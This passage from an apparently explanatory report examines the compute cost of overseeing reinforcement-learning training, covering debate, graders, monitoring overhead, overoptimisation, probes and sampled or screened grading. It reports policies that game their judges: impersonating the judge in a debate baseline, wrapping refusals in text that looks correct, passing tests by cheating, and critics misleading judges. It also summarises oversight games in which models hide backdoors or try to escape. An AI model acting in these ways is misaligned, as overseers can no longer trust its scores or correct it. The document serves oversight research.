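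In return, debate kept the judge useful for much longer. In the baseline, the model learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text, and accuracy fell as the reward rose. Under debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady, compared with a peak of 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training with verified answers.

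The experiment also suggests that developers probably have to pay to train the critic, since a frozen critic did no better than no critic in preliminary tests. Critiques had to be limited to 150 words because, without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by swaying the judge with long critiques. The limit was not needed to save money, and it also stopped the critic from fully explaining subtle errors.

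Cutting extra debate turns may be a better way to save. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that on code and logic problems, most of the test-time gain came from the critic's opening turn, and rebuttals made no difference. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit from a rebuttal with their standard judge, but when they deliberately weakened the judge, adding a rebuttal brought accuracy close to that of the standard judge with a single critique. A developer can therefore replace some of the judge's compute with another turn of debate.

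None of these figures includes human labour, some of which is still needed even if a trained model replaces the human judge in most debates. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows theoretically that training needs as many human judgements as the number of times the debate's verification procedure consults a person. If the protocol limits that number, the human work stays bounded however complex the debaters' computations become.

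### OpenAI's 20% figure

OpenAI has published one of the few figures for the compute overhead of oversight at a leading closed developer. After a security incident in July 2026, it expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", with substantial variation between training and evaluation workloads.

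The 20% applies only to inference, which in a reinforcement-learning run is the generation of rollouts. If generation is half of the run's cost, as it was for MiMo-V2.6-Pro before grading, monitoring every rollout has a *k* of about 0.10. If generation takes 70% of the chip time, *k* is about 0.14. At a post-training share of 50%, monitoring would raise the total training bill by 5–7%.

Even that may be too high for all of post-training. OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, on models at least as capable as its Sol model, but not for runs without tools. For Astra, a more capable model, the requirement covers all inference with tools, including use outside training. The cost of monitoring that outside use doesn't belong in a training bill.

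A compute ratio also leaves out delay and the cost of securing research environments. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its safeguards, and said that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### What oversight costs in capability

A developer that can't increase its budget has to pay for oversight by doing less of something else. If the reinforcement-learning budget is fixed, a scheme with ratio *k* leaves 1/(1 + *k*) of the compute for generating rollouts and learning from them. Under a logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in that compute adds *g* points, so the loss is

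*g* × log₁₀(1 + *k*)

| *k* | Part of a tenfold gain lost | Points lost if *g* = 8 | Points lost if *g* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

Grading on Xiaomi's scale therefore uses up about 6% of the gain from ten times as much reinforcement learning, and a scheme that doubles the cost of the run uses up about 30%.

The formula doesn't include post-training's share. This is still true if the developer has a fixed total budget and can move money between stages, because in the simple model of returns a higher price for reinforcement learning doesn't change the best split. The developer spends the same amount on reinforcement learning but gets less of it, so the same formula gives the loss.

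Evidence for the logarithmic law extends beyond Shen and colleagues' small chess models. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its reinforcement-learning recipe for MAI-Thinking-1, a language model with 35 billion active parameters, sustains "long, log-linear performance improvement".

#### Why shallow returns make oversight cheaper

When returns flatten, the same reduction in compute lowers the pass rate by fewer points. In the invented run from the discussion of scaling laws, for example, the pass rate levels off towards 61%. Suppose the run's base model took 64,000 GPU-hours to pretrain, and the developer adds a scheme with a *k* of 1. The developer can either spend more to cover the scheme or keep the budget fixed and halve the compute for everything else in the run.

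| Reinforcement learning (GPU-hours) | Post-training share | Added to the bill if the developer pays extra | Points lost if the budget is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 6% | 6% | 6.7 |
| 8,000 | 11% | 11% | 5.3 |
| 16,000 | 20% | 20% | 3.6 |
| 32,000 | 33% | 33% | 2.1 |
| 64,000 | 50% | 50% | 1.1 |

As the run gets longer, oversight becomes about eight times as expensive relative to the bill, while the capability lost to it falls by five-sixths. With a *k* of 0.145, the loss would fall from 1.2 points to 0.2. A developer in the last row could give up half of its reinforcement learning and lose very little capability.

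This trade-off could be less favorable for a developer that keeps adding valuable new tasks, because it may stay on the steep part of the curve, where oversight is expensive and greatly reduces capability. It could also be less favorable if customers choose whichever model scores highest, since the last point or two may then be worth a great deal.

The loss can also be expressed as a delay, which is closer to Hubinger's idea of training competitiveness. If a developer's reinforcement-learning compute grows tenfold a year, a *k* of 1 sets it back three to four months, and a *k* of 0.145 about three weeks. If compute grows only threefold a year, the delays roughly double, to seven or eight months for a *k* of 1 and six weeks for a *k* of 0.145.

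#### When oversight improves the model

The calculation so far leaves out any capability gained from better judgement, and Xiaomi's results suggest that there is some. In Xiaomi's plot of score against cost, MiMo-V2.6-Pro rose from 58.4 to 72.6 on the DeepSWE coding benchmark for $2.6 million. At that average rate, spending the $330,000 for grading on further training instead would have added 1.8 points, and probably less near the end of the run. In a separate comparison on the smaller Flash model, the graded run peaked 4.9 points above the run that used only tests. The comparison had several confounding factors and the models differ in size, but grading probably paid for itself on coding tasks.

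The debate experiment shows a more basic problem with the formula. The assumption of logarithmic returns depends on the reward continuing to measure the right thing. Once the model in Kenton and colleagues' baseline had learned to fool the judge, further training made it less accurate. Beyond that point, moving compute from training to oversight does not reduce capability.

### Has nearly free oversight ended?

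One reading of these numbers is that cheap oversight was a product of small post-training budgets and is now ending. At InstructGPT's share, even a scheme with a *k* of 3 would have added only about 5% to the bill. Suppose a developer is willing to add 5% today. The largest *k* it can afford is 5% divided by *s*:

| Post-training share | Largest *k* for a 5% increase |
|---|---|
| 1.75% | 2.9 |
| 9% | 0.56 |
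| 50% | 0.10 |
| 85% | 0.06 |

When post-training takes up 50% of total training compute, an oversight allowance that would have covered a full debate on every rollout at a smaller share covers only a single reading of each rollout by a reward model as large as the policy. This conclusion holds for schemes that do substantial work on every rollout.

This reading is less convincing as a description of the whole industry, because there is little evidence for shares of 50% and above. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the estimated share is 8–18%, so doubling the cost of post-training would add 8–18% to the total training cost. That is a significant expense, but a developer with a modest lead might accept it. The reading also doesn't apply to one-off schemes such as Anthropic's, whose overhead falls as training grows. The capability lost to oversight doesn't depend on the share, so a developer on the flat part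 of the curve may find oversight easier to accept than before.

### Or is grading already part of the baseline?

The opposite view is that better oversight adds little cost because developers already pay for judging. Lambert lists graders and monitoring among the reasons that frontier reinforcement learning uses far more compute than one would estimate from smaller runs. Developers also have a long record of paying for models used only in training. Irving and colleagues cited the value model as a precedent when they considered whether debate would be competitive. The value model in a PPO run uses two-thirds as much compute as the rest of the run combined, by FLOP count, and developers discard it afterwards.

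If a run already has grading with a ratio of *k*₀, replacing it with a scheme of ratio *k*₁ raises the cost of post-training by a fraction (*k*₁ − *k*₀)/(1 + *k*₀). The table uses Xiaomi's ratio of 0.145 as *k*₀ and assumes that post-training, including the existing grading, makes up 50% of total training compute.

| Change | Increase in post-training cost | Increase in the total bill |
|---|---|---|
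| The existing grader writes 500 more tokens about each 130,000-token rollout | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| A tool-using grader judges every rollout (*k* = 0.33) | 16% | 8% |
| Full debate replaces the grading (*k* = 2.2) | 179% | 90% |

The grader has already read the rollout, so asking it one more question, such as whether the agent exceeded its instructions, adds almost nothing to the cost. Additions this small remain inexpensive even when post-training makes up a high share of total training compute. Debate is much more expensive, increasing the total cost by 110%, or by 90% after subtracting the existing grading.

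An extra question is useful only to the extent that the existing grader can answer it. Xiaomi's coding grader mainly compares the quality of solutions, although it also catches copied answers, and it may be a poor judge of deception or of harm outside the task. Some tasks, such as Xiaomi's cybersecurity ones, have no learned judge to extend, so a grader for the agent's behaviour there would be a new cost. The cybersecurity tasks make up only 4% of the total. If their rollouts cost the same as the others, a grader with a *k* of 0.33 on those tasks alone would raise the *k* for the whole run by about 0.013.

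## Deciding how much oversight to buy and how to make it cheaper

The formula *k* × *s* holds the oversight ratio *k* fixed, which is fair for describing cost but does not account for the quality of the grader's judgements. A policy that trains for thousands of steps has thousands of chances to find the grader's mistakes, so a developer that lengthens its reinforcement learning may have to raise *k* just to keep the scores meaningful.

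### Why longer training can need a better judge

Training against an imperfect reward often improves a model at first and then makes it worse, even though the reward keeps rising. This is called overoptimisation. To measure it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels. They then trained a policy against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to measure its true score.

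For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

R = d(α − β log d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and it measures how far the policy has moved. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how soon the gain turns into a loss. The score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. In these runs *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a developer that trained for about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak would lose everything it had gained.

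Larger reward models had a lower β, while α barely changed. The table shows the effect for two invented reward models with α = 1, scaled so that the smaller one peaks at step 1,000.

| Training steps | True score, smaller reward model (β = 0.333) | True score, larger reward model (β = 0.300) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,400 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 2,700 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

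The lower β lets the run continue about 40% longer and reach a peak 26% higher. Moving the peak to step 10,000 would require cutting β by 43%. Each tenfold increase in the size of the reward model lowered β by roughly the same amount, so a much longer run could need a far larger reward model, which would also raise *k*.

Training the reward model on more data also helped, and this is a one-off cost that doesn't change *k*. The data has to be new, because four times as many comparisons gave much better results, but four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes this gap. A developer therefore can't yet calculate how many labels would replace a larger reward model.

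Overoptimization also occurs in methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods.

### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with current models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b served as the gold judge, and judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were trained on its scores. As in the earlier experiment, policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning all ended up with a high reward and a poor true score. Using a larger judge raised the peak true score and delayed the decline, but did not prevent it.

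Policies trained with reasoning judges looked much better, because their scores from the gold judge kept rising. But when the researchers read one policy's answers, they found it had learned to refuse requests and surround each refusal with text that made it look correct. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The extra spending on judging had produced a failure that was harder to see. The small judges had been trained on the gold judge's reasoning, so they may have had the same weaknesses.

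The reasoning also took a lot of compute. Each policy trained on four machines with eight GPUs each, and the reasoning judge used another four machines, so *k* was about 1 in GPU time. The next table compares several judges by the length of their reasoning and their agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Tokens of reasoning | Agreement | Gold judge's score for the trained policies |
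|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, low effort | 43 | 79.9 | Fell after early gains |
| 8 billion, medium effort | 200 | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort |
| 8 billion, high effort | 982 | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, given rubrics | 0 | 89.7 | Fell after early gains |

The last two judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on the test set but had opposite effects in training. A grader's benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when a policy is trained to score well with it.

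Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how often judges came to accept wrong answers that they would have rejected at the start of training. The policies were small models solving school-level maths problems, and the judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. With a half-billion-parameter policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge from the Qwen2.5 family came to accept 98% of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. The proportion was 82% for the 3-billion version and 37% for the 7-billion one.

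By the FLOP rules, these judges have a *k* of about 0.8, 1.6 and 3.9, so even a judge that used nearly four times as much compute as the rest of the run lost more than a third of its ground. Size also predicted these losses poorly across model families. Llama's 8-billion-parameter judge lost 67% and OLMo's 7-billion-parameter judge lost 85%, though both used about as much compute as the Qwen judge that lost 37%. A developer would do well to try several judges of the same size in short runs before paying for a bigger one.

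According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), combining several reward models reduces overoptimisation without removing it, and judges from different model families can share errors. A developer can instead limit where it relies on a learned judge. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar answers better, but it still kept maths out of the training stage that used the reward model. Including maths had lowered the score on a competition benchmark by 2%.

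### Must the grader grow with the policy?

If only the grader's own quality matters, a developer could keep the same grader as its policies grow, and *k* would fall. But the grader has to improve along with the policy if the gap between them is what matters.

The evidence is mixed on whether a judge with a bigger lead over the policy gives more protection. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model and found that both peaked after moving almost the same distance. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that a policy exploited its judge faster when they weakened the judge. To separate the effect of the judge's lead from that of its quality, Wang compared a pair of runs in which the judge was worse but had a larger lead with a pair in which the judge was better but had a smaller lead. The policy facing the judge with the larger lead reached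 the halfway mark 3.5 times sooner, which counts against the idea that a bigger lead protects more. But twelve combinations of policy and judge were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Nearly all the judges were also at least as strong as the policy, so the result provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied that case directly. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it, and gave each language model a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo is the rating system used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

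1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

so an overseer rated 100 points below the attacker wins 36% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins 9%. They then plotted these ratings against general ability, measured by how people vote on Chatbot Arena, a public site that compares chatbots.

| Game | Overseer's task | Which side gains more from general ability | Success with a 400-point gap in general ability |
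|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

The success rates assume the best chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one, and every check has to succeed. The success rate for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

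These gaps are in Elo points and don't convert into parameters, so the study can't give a value for *k*. It does suggest that a grader kept unchanged over several generations of policy would fall badly behind. Using a copy of the current policy as the grader, as DeepSeek did for V4, closes the gap in general ability and ties the grader's cost per token to the policy's. That might be enough in games like the first two. In Backdoor Code, the attacker's rating rose faster than the overseer's, so a grader of equal ability would still fall further behind as models improved. Even there, stronger models mostly got better at writing backdoors that worked, and those backdoors were no harder to spot. The models were also only playing a role assigned in a prompt, which is very different from training against a grader for weeks.

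### Whether trained critics improve the judging

A critique model can also strengthen a judge. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to point out errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, then ranked several critiques of each altered answer. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then used it to train CriticGPT.

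CriticGPT, a model trained to critique code, caught more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. On naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. By a simple extrapolation, a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many bugs. Training a critic once can therefore avoid the need to run a much bigger one on every rollout.

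When CriticGPT pointed out a problem in an answer that a first reviewer had rated flawless, a second reviewer who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers working without critiques did so in 6% of cases.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques identified more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. The best version searched 28 candidate critiques for each answer, which would be very expensive in a large reinforcement-learning run. More importantly, McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether the critiques led to a better final model, because that would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data.

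The debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closest to filling that gap, because its critic trained alongside the policy and kept the judge useful for longer. Without that critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its verdicts got worse. Keeping the judge useful for longer matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because on tasks without known answers a developer can't tell when accuracy peaked and return to that point.

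Their other results are less encouraging. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when it trained on the correct answers, but it was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the truth. Some of the money spent on a better critic may be wasted if the judge can't use its arguments. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. There is now direct evidence that a trained critic can protect a judge during training, but the evidence comes from maths problems, and the protection depends on careful limits on the critic.

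A critic can also help before the main run starts. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a critic built from human critiques to help train a generative reward model, which then runs without the critic. The method improved results on seven reward-model benchmarks and in policy training. The critic adds nothing to *k* because it never processes rollouts from the main run.

### Ways to make a scheme cheaper

#### Use a smaller grader

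Most graders write out a verdict, but a small model's internal activations can contain a better judgement than the one it writes. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier (a "probe") on the activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Given an answer and one rubric item, the probe outputs the probability that the answer meets that item. On science questions, the probe raised the small model's score for agreement with GPT-4o from 0.44 to 0.84.

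They then used the probe as the reward in a training run and compared it with an 8-billion-parameter grader that wrote its verdicts. Judging took 2.33 hours with the probe and 24.98 hours with the larger grader. The policy trained with the probe also scored higher on the rubrics (0.643 vs. 0.594). Labelling the probe's training data cost about $2.43, and later runs on similar rubrics can reuse it.

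Bigger probes were more accurate on the fixed test set but produced worse policies, apparently because they gave so many answers nearly the same high reward that the policy had little to learn from. A developer can watch for this by tracking the spread of rewards within each group of rollouts.

A small grader also tends to make its mistakes on hard cases, so its average accuracy hides them. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate a computer. Across the whole test set, a judge that cost 42 times less was only about 3 percentage points less accurate. On the hard cases, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% at a cost of about $100 for the full set, the best judge under $3 scored 57.0%, and the cheapest scored below 50%. Anyone who proposes a small grader should report its accuracy on hard cases separately.

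#### Judge only some rollouts

Grading one rollout in ten cuts *k* by 90%. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) measured the effect in a system that checks a model's answers during deployment, and judging time fell from 6,320 seconds to 630. But the system took ten times as long to gather enough evidence to certify the model as reliable.

Rare problems in training would take longer to find if developers graded only a sample of rollouts. Suppose one rollout in a thousand contains a serious violation and each step has 512 rollouts. Grading every rollout would find a violation about every two steps, and grading a tenth of them would find one about every 20 steps.

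Sampling also weakens the incentive to behave well. Suppose a rollout that cheats always passes the tests, and the grader sets its reward to zero if it is sampled. Under 10% grading, cheating then earns an average reward of 0.9, while honest work that succeeds half of the time earns 0.5. To remove the advantage of cheating, the developer would have to grade half of the rollouts or impose a penalty of at least 4 for each cheat it catches. A penalty that large does a lot of harm when the grader is wrong. Sampling is therefore better suited to measuring how often a behavior occurs than to supplying the reward. If sampled grading isn't deterring violations, their rate in the graded sample will keep rising.

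Developers can also skip groups of rollouts that provide no training signal. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) reports that a few rollouts are usually enough to tell whether a whole group will pass or fail, and its method abandons such groups early. A grader wouldn't have to read the abandoned rollouts. But a policy that has learned to cheat would also produce groups in which every rollout passes the tests, so some of these groups still need grading.

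#### Screen cheaply and review the doubtful cases

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used a small reward model that compares two answers and estimates how unfamiliar the pair is. They sent unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a far more expensive judge. These are the results on RM-Bench, a difficult test of reward models.

| Pairs sent to the expensive judge | Accuracy, least certain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, least certain pairs sent |
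|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

Sending 44% of the pairs achieved 69% of the possible gain and took 53% of the time needed to send them all. Time fell less than the number of calls did because doubtful cases take longer to judge.

The scheme's ratio is *k*₁ + *fhk*₂, where *k*₁ is the screen's ratio, *k*₂ is the review's, *f* is the fraction of rollouts the screen forwards, and *h* is how long those rollouts take relative to the average. In the earlier estimates of chip time, *k* was 0.10 for a reward-model pass and 0.33 for a tool-using grader. Forwarding 20% of rollouts with *h* at 1.3 gives 0.19, a little over 40% below the grader's 0.33. The screen accounts for most of what remains, so forwarding fewer rollouts wouldn't save much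 more.

In reinforcement learning, sending 18% of pairs to the expensive judge raised the policy's win rate on a chat benchmark from 28.1% to 29.8%, while sending a similar number chosen at random gave 28.5%. Xu and colleagues never had the expensive judge evaluate every pair, so we don't know how much final quality is lost by screening.

Screening can save more when the full check is an experiment. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), models proposed changes to machine-learning programs, and a critic scored the proposals it was confident about. Only 36.3% needed a real test, so 10,000 tests lasted for about 110 training steps instead of 40. The average score of a 9-billion-parameter model rose from 19.57 to 25.21. The comparison leaves out the critic's compute, so it doesn't show that the whole run used less compute.

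All such schemes depend on the screening model assigning low confidence to the cases that need full review. A policy can learn to write answers that the screening model confidently gets wrong, and those answers will never reach full review. Sending a small random sample of the confident cases for full review would reveal this, because the two verdicts would differ increasingly often as training went on.

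#### Write rubrics once and reuse them

Writing a new rubric for every task takes tokens, time and money, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests storing rubrics for reuse as one remedy. Few measurements of the savings exist, but they can be estimated. Under the earlier assumptions, writing a 5,000-token rubric for every 20,000-token rollout gives a *k* of 0.175 in chip time. Writing the rubric once and using it for 16 rollouts lowers *k* to 0.011, and reusing it when the task is repeated in later steps lowers *k* further. The grader still has to read each rollout, so reuse saves only on writing the rubric.

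A stored rubric covers only the faults its author thought of. The policy can learn to satisfy every item without improving its answers, as happened with the judge with rubrics in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The sign of this is a rubric score that keeps rising while people who compare answers without seeing the rubric stop preferring the newer ones.

### When the grader is slow

Oversight can slow training as well as use compute. In synchronous training, the policy can't update until every rollout in the batch has a score, so one late score delays the whole cluster.

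*JURY-RL* (2026) gives timings for a run with 128 questions per step. Generating and learning took about 100 seconds. A judge with 72 billion parameters added about 80 seconds, and a formal verifier that checks proofs in the language Lean added about 200. Both checked only the most common answer among each question's rollouts, so judging every rollout would have taken longer.

The cost of the wait depends on whether the policy's chips can run other work in the meantime. Suppose the policy runs on 100 chips and the judge on a separate 25.

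| Arrangement | Chip-seconds per step | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 10,000 | 0 |
| Policy waits 80 seconds for the judge | 22,500 | 1.25 |
| Judging fully overlaps with other work | 12,500 | 0.25 |

The judge does the same work in the last two rows, but waiting makes it five times as expensive. But overlap can't make a verifier that needs 200 seconds per step keep up with a policy that needs 100. In that case, the developer has to give the verifier more chips or let the policy slow down.

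In the simplest form of overlap, the grader starts on groups that finish early while other rollouts in the same step are still running, as Xiaomi's does. Long agent sessions leave plenty of time for this. A grader that takes ten minutes adds only about a tenth to a 93-minute rollout, the median in Microsoft AI's run. The final group still has to wait for its grade, and developers may be tempted to set a time limit on grading. The cases that exceed it will tend to be the long, difficult ones that most need a grader. Counting timeouts by task type would show whether this is happening.

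Asynchronous training removes the wait by letting the policy generate new rollouts and keep updating before the old scores arrive, but the data it trains on is staler. If an update takes 100 seconds and scoring takes 200, the policy learns from rollouts written by a version of itself at least two updates old. As the two versions drift apart, more tokens reach GRPO's cap on updates and contribute nothing to training. The developer may also discard the oldest rollouts after paying to generate and grade them.

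Staleness would show up as a growing fraction of capped tokens and a lower score for the same number of rollouts. A fair test of an asynchronous scheme therefore compares scores after equal spending, because a run can complete more steps per hour while the model learns less.

### Checking a claim that a scheme is cheap

The probe that Xie and colleagues trained used 10.7 times less judging time than the larger grader. A developer can use five checks to work out how much of that saving would carry over to its training bill.

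1. Find the unit. The 10.7 refers to hours of judging, added up over calls that ran in parallel. The whole run took 8.9 hours instead of 11.2, so it was only 1.26 times as fast.
2. Find the baseline. Here it is a grader with 8 billion parameters that writes out its verdicts. For a developer that now uses a rule or a test, the probe would be an added cost.
3. Multiply by post-training's share of the bill, in the same unit. If post-training is 20% of the bill and its cost falls in line with the time it takes, a run that is 1.26 times as fast saves about 4% of the total.
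4. Work out *k* from the chip time or FLOP of the judge and of the rest of the run. Dividing 2.33 hours of judging by the 8.9 hours that the run lasted would not give *k*, because the second figure doesn't count chips.
5. Compare quality at equal compute, late in the run as well as at its peak, using a judge that had no part in training. The probe's policy scored higher after a cheaper run, which is a good sign. But GPT-4o supplied both the probe's training labels and the final scores, and the human reviewers compared the policy only with the untrained model, preferring it in 72 cases out of 100.
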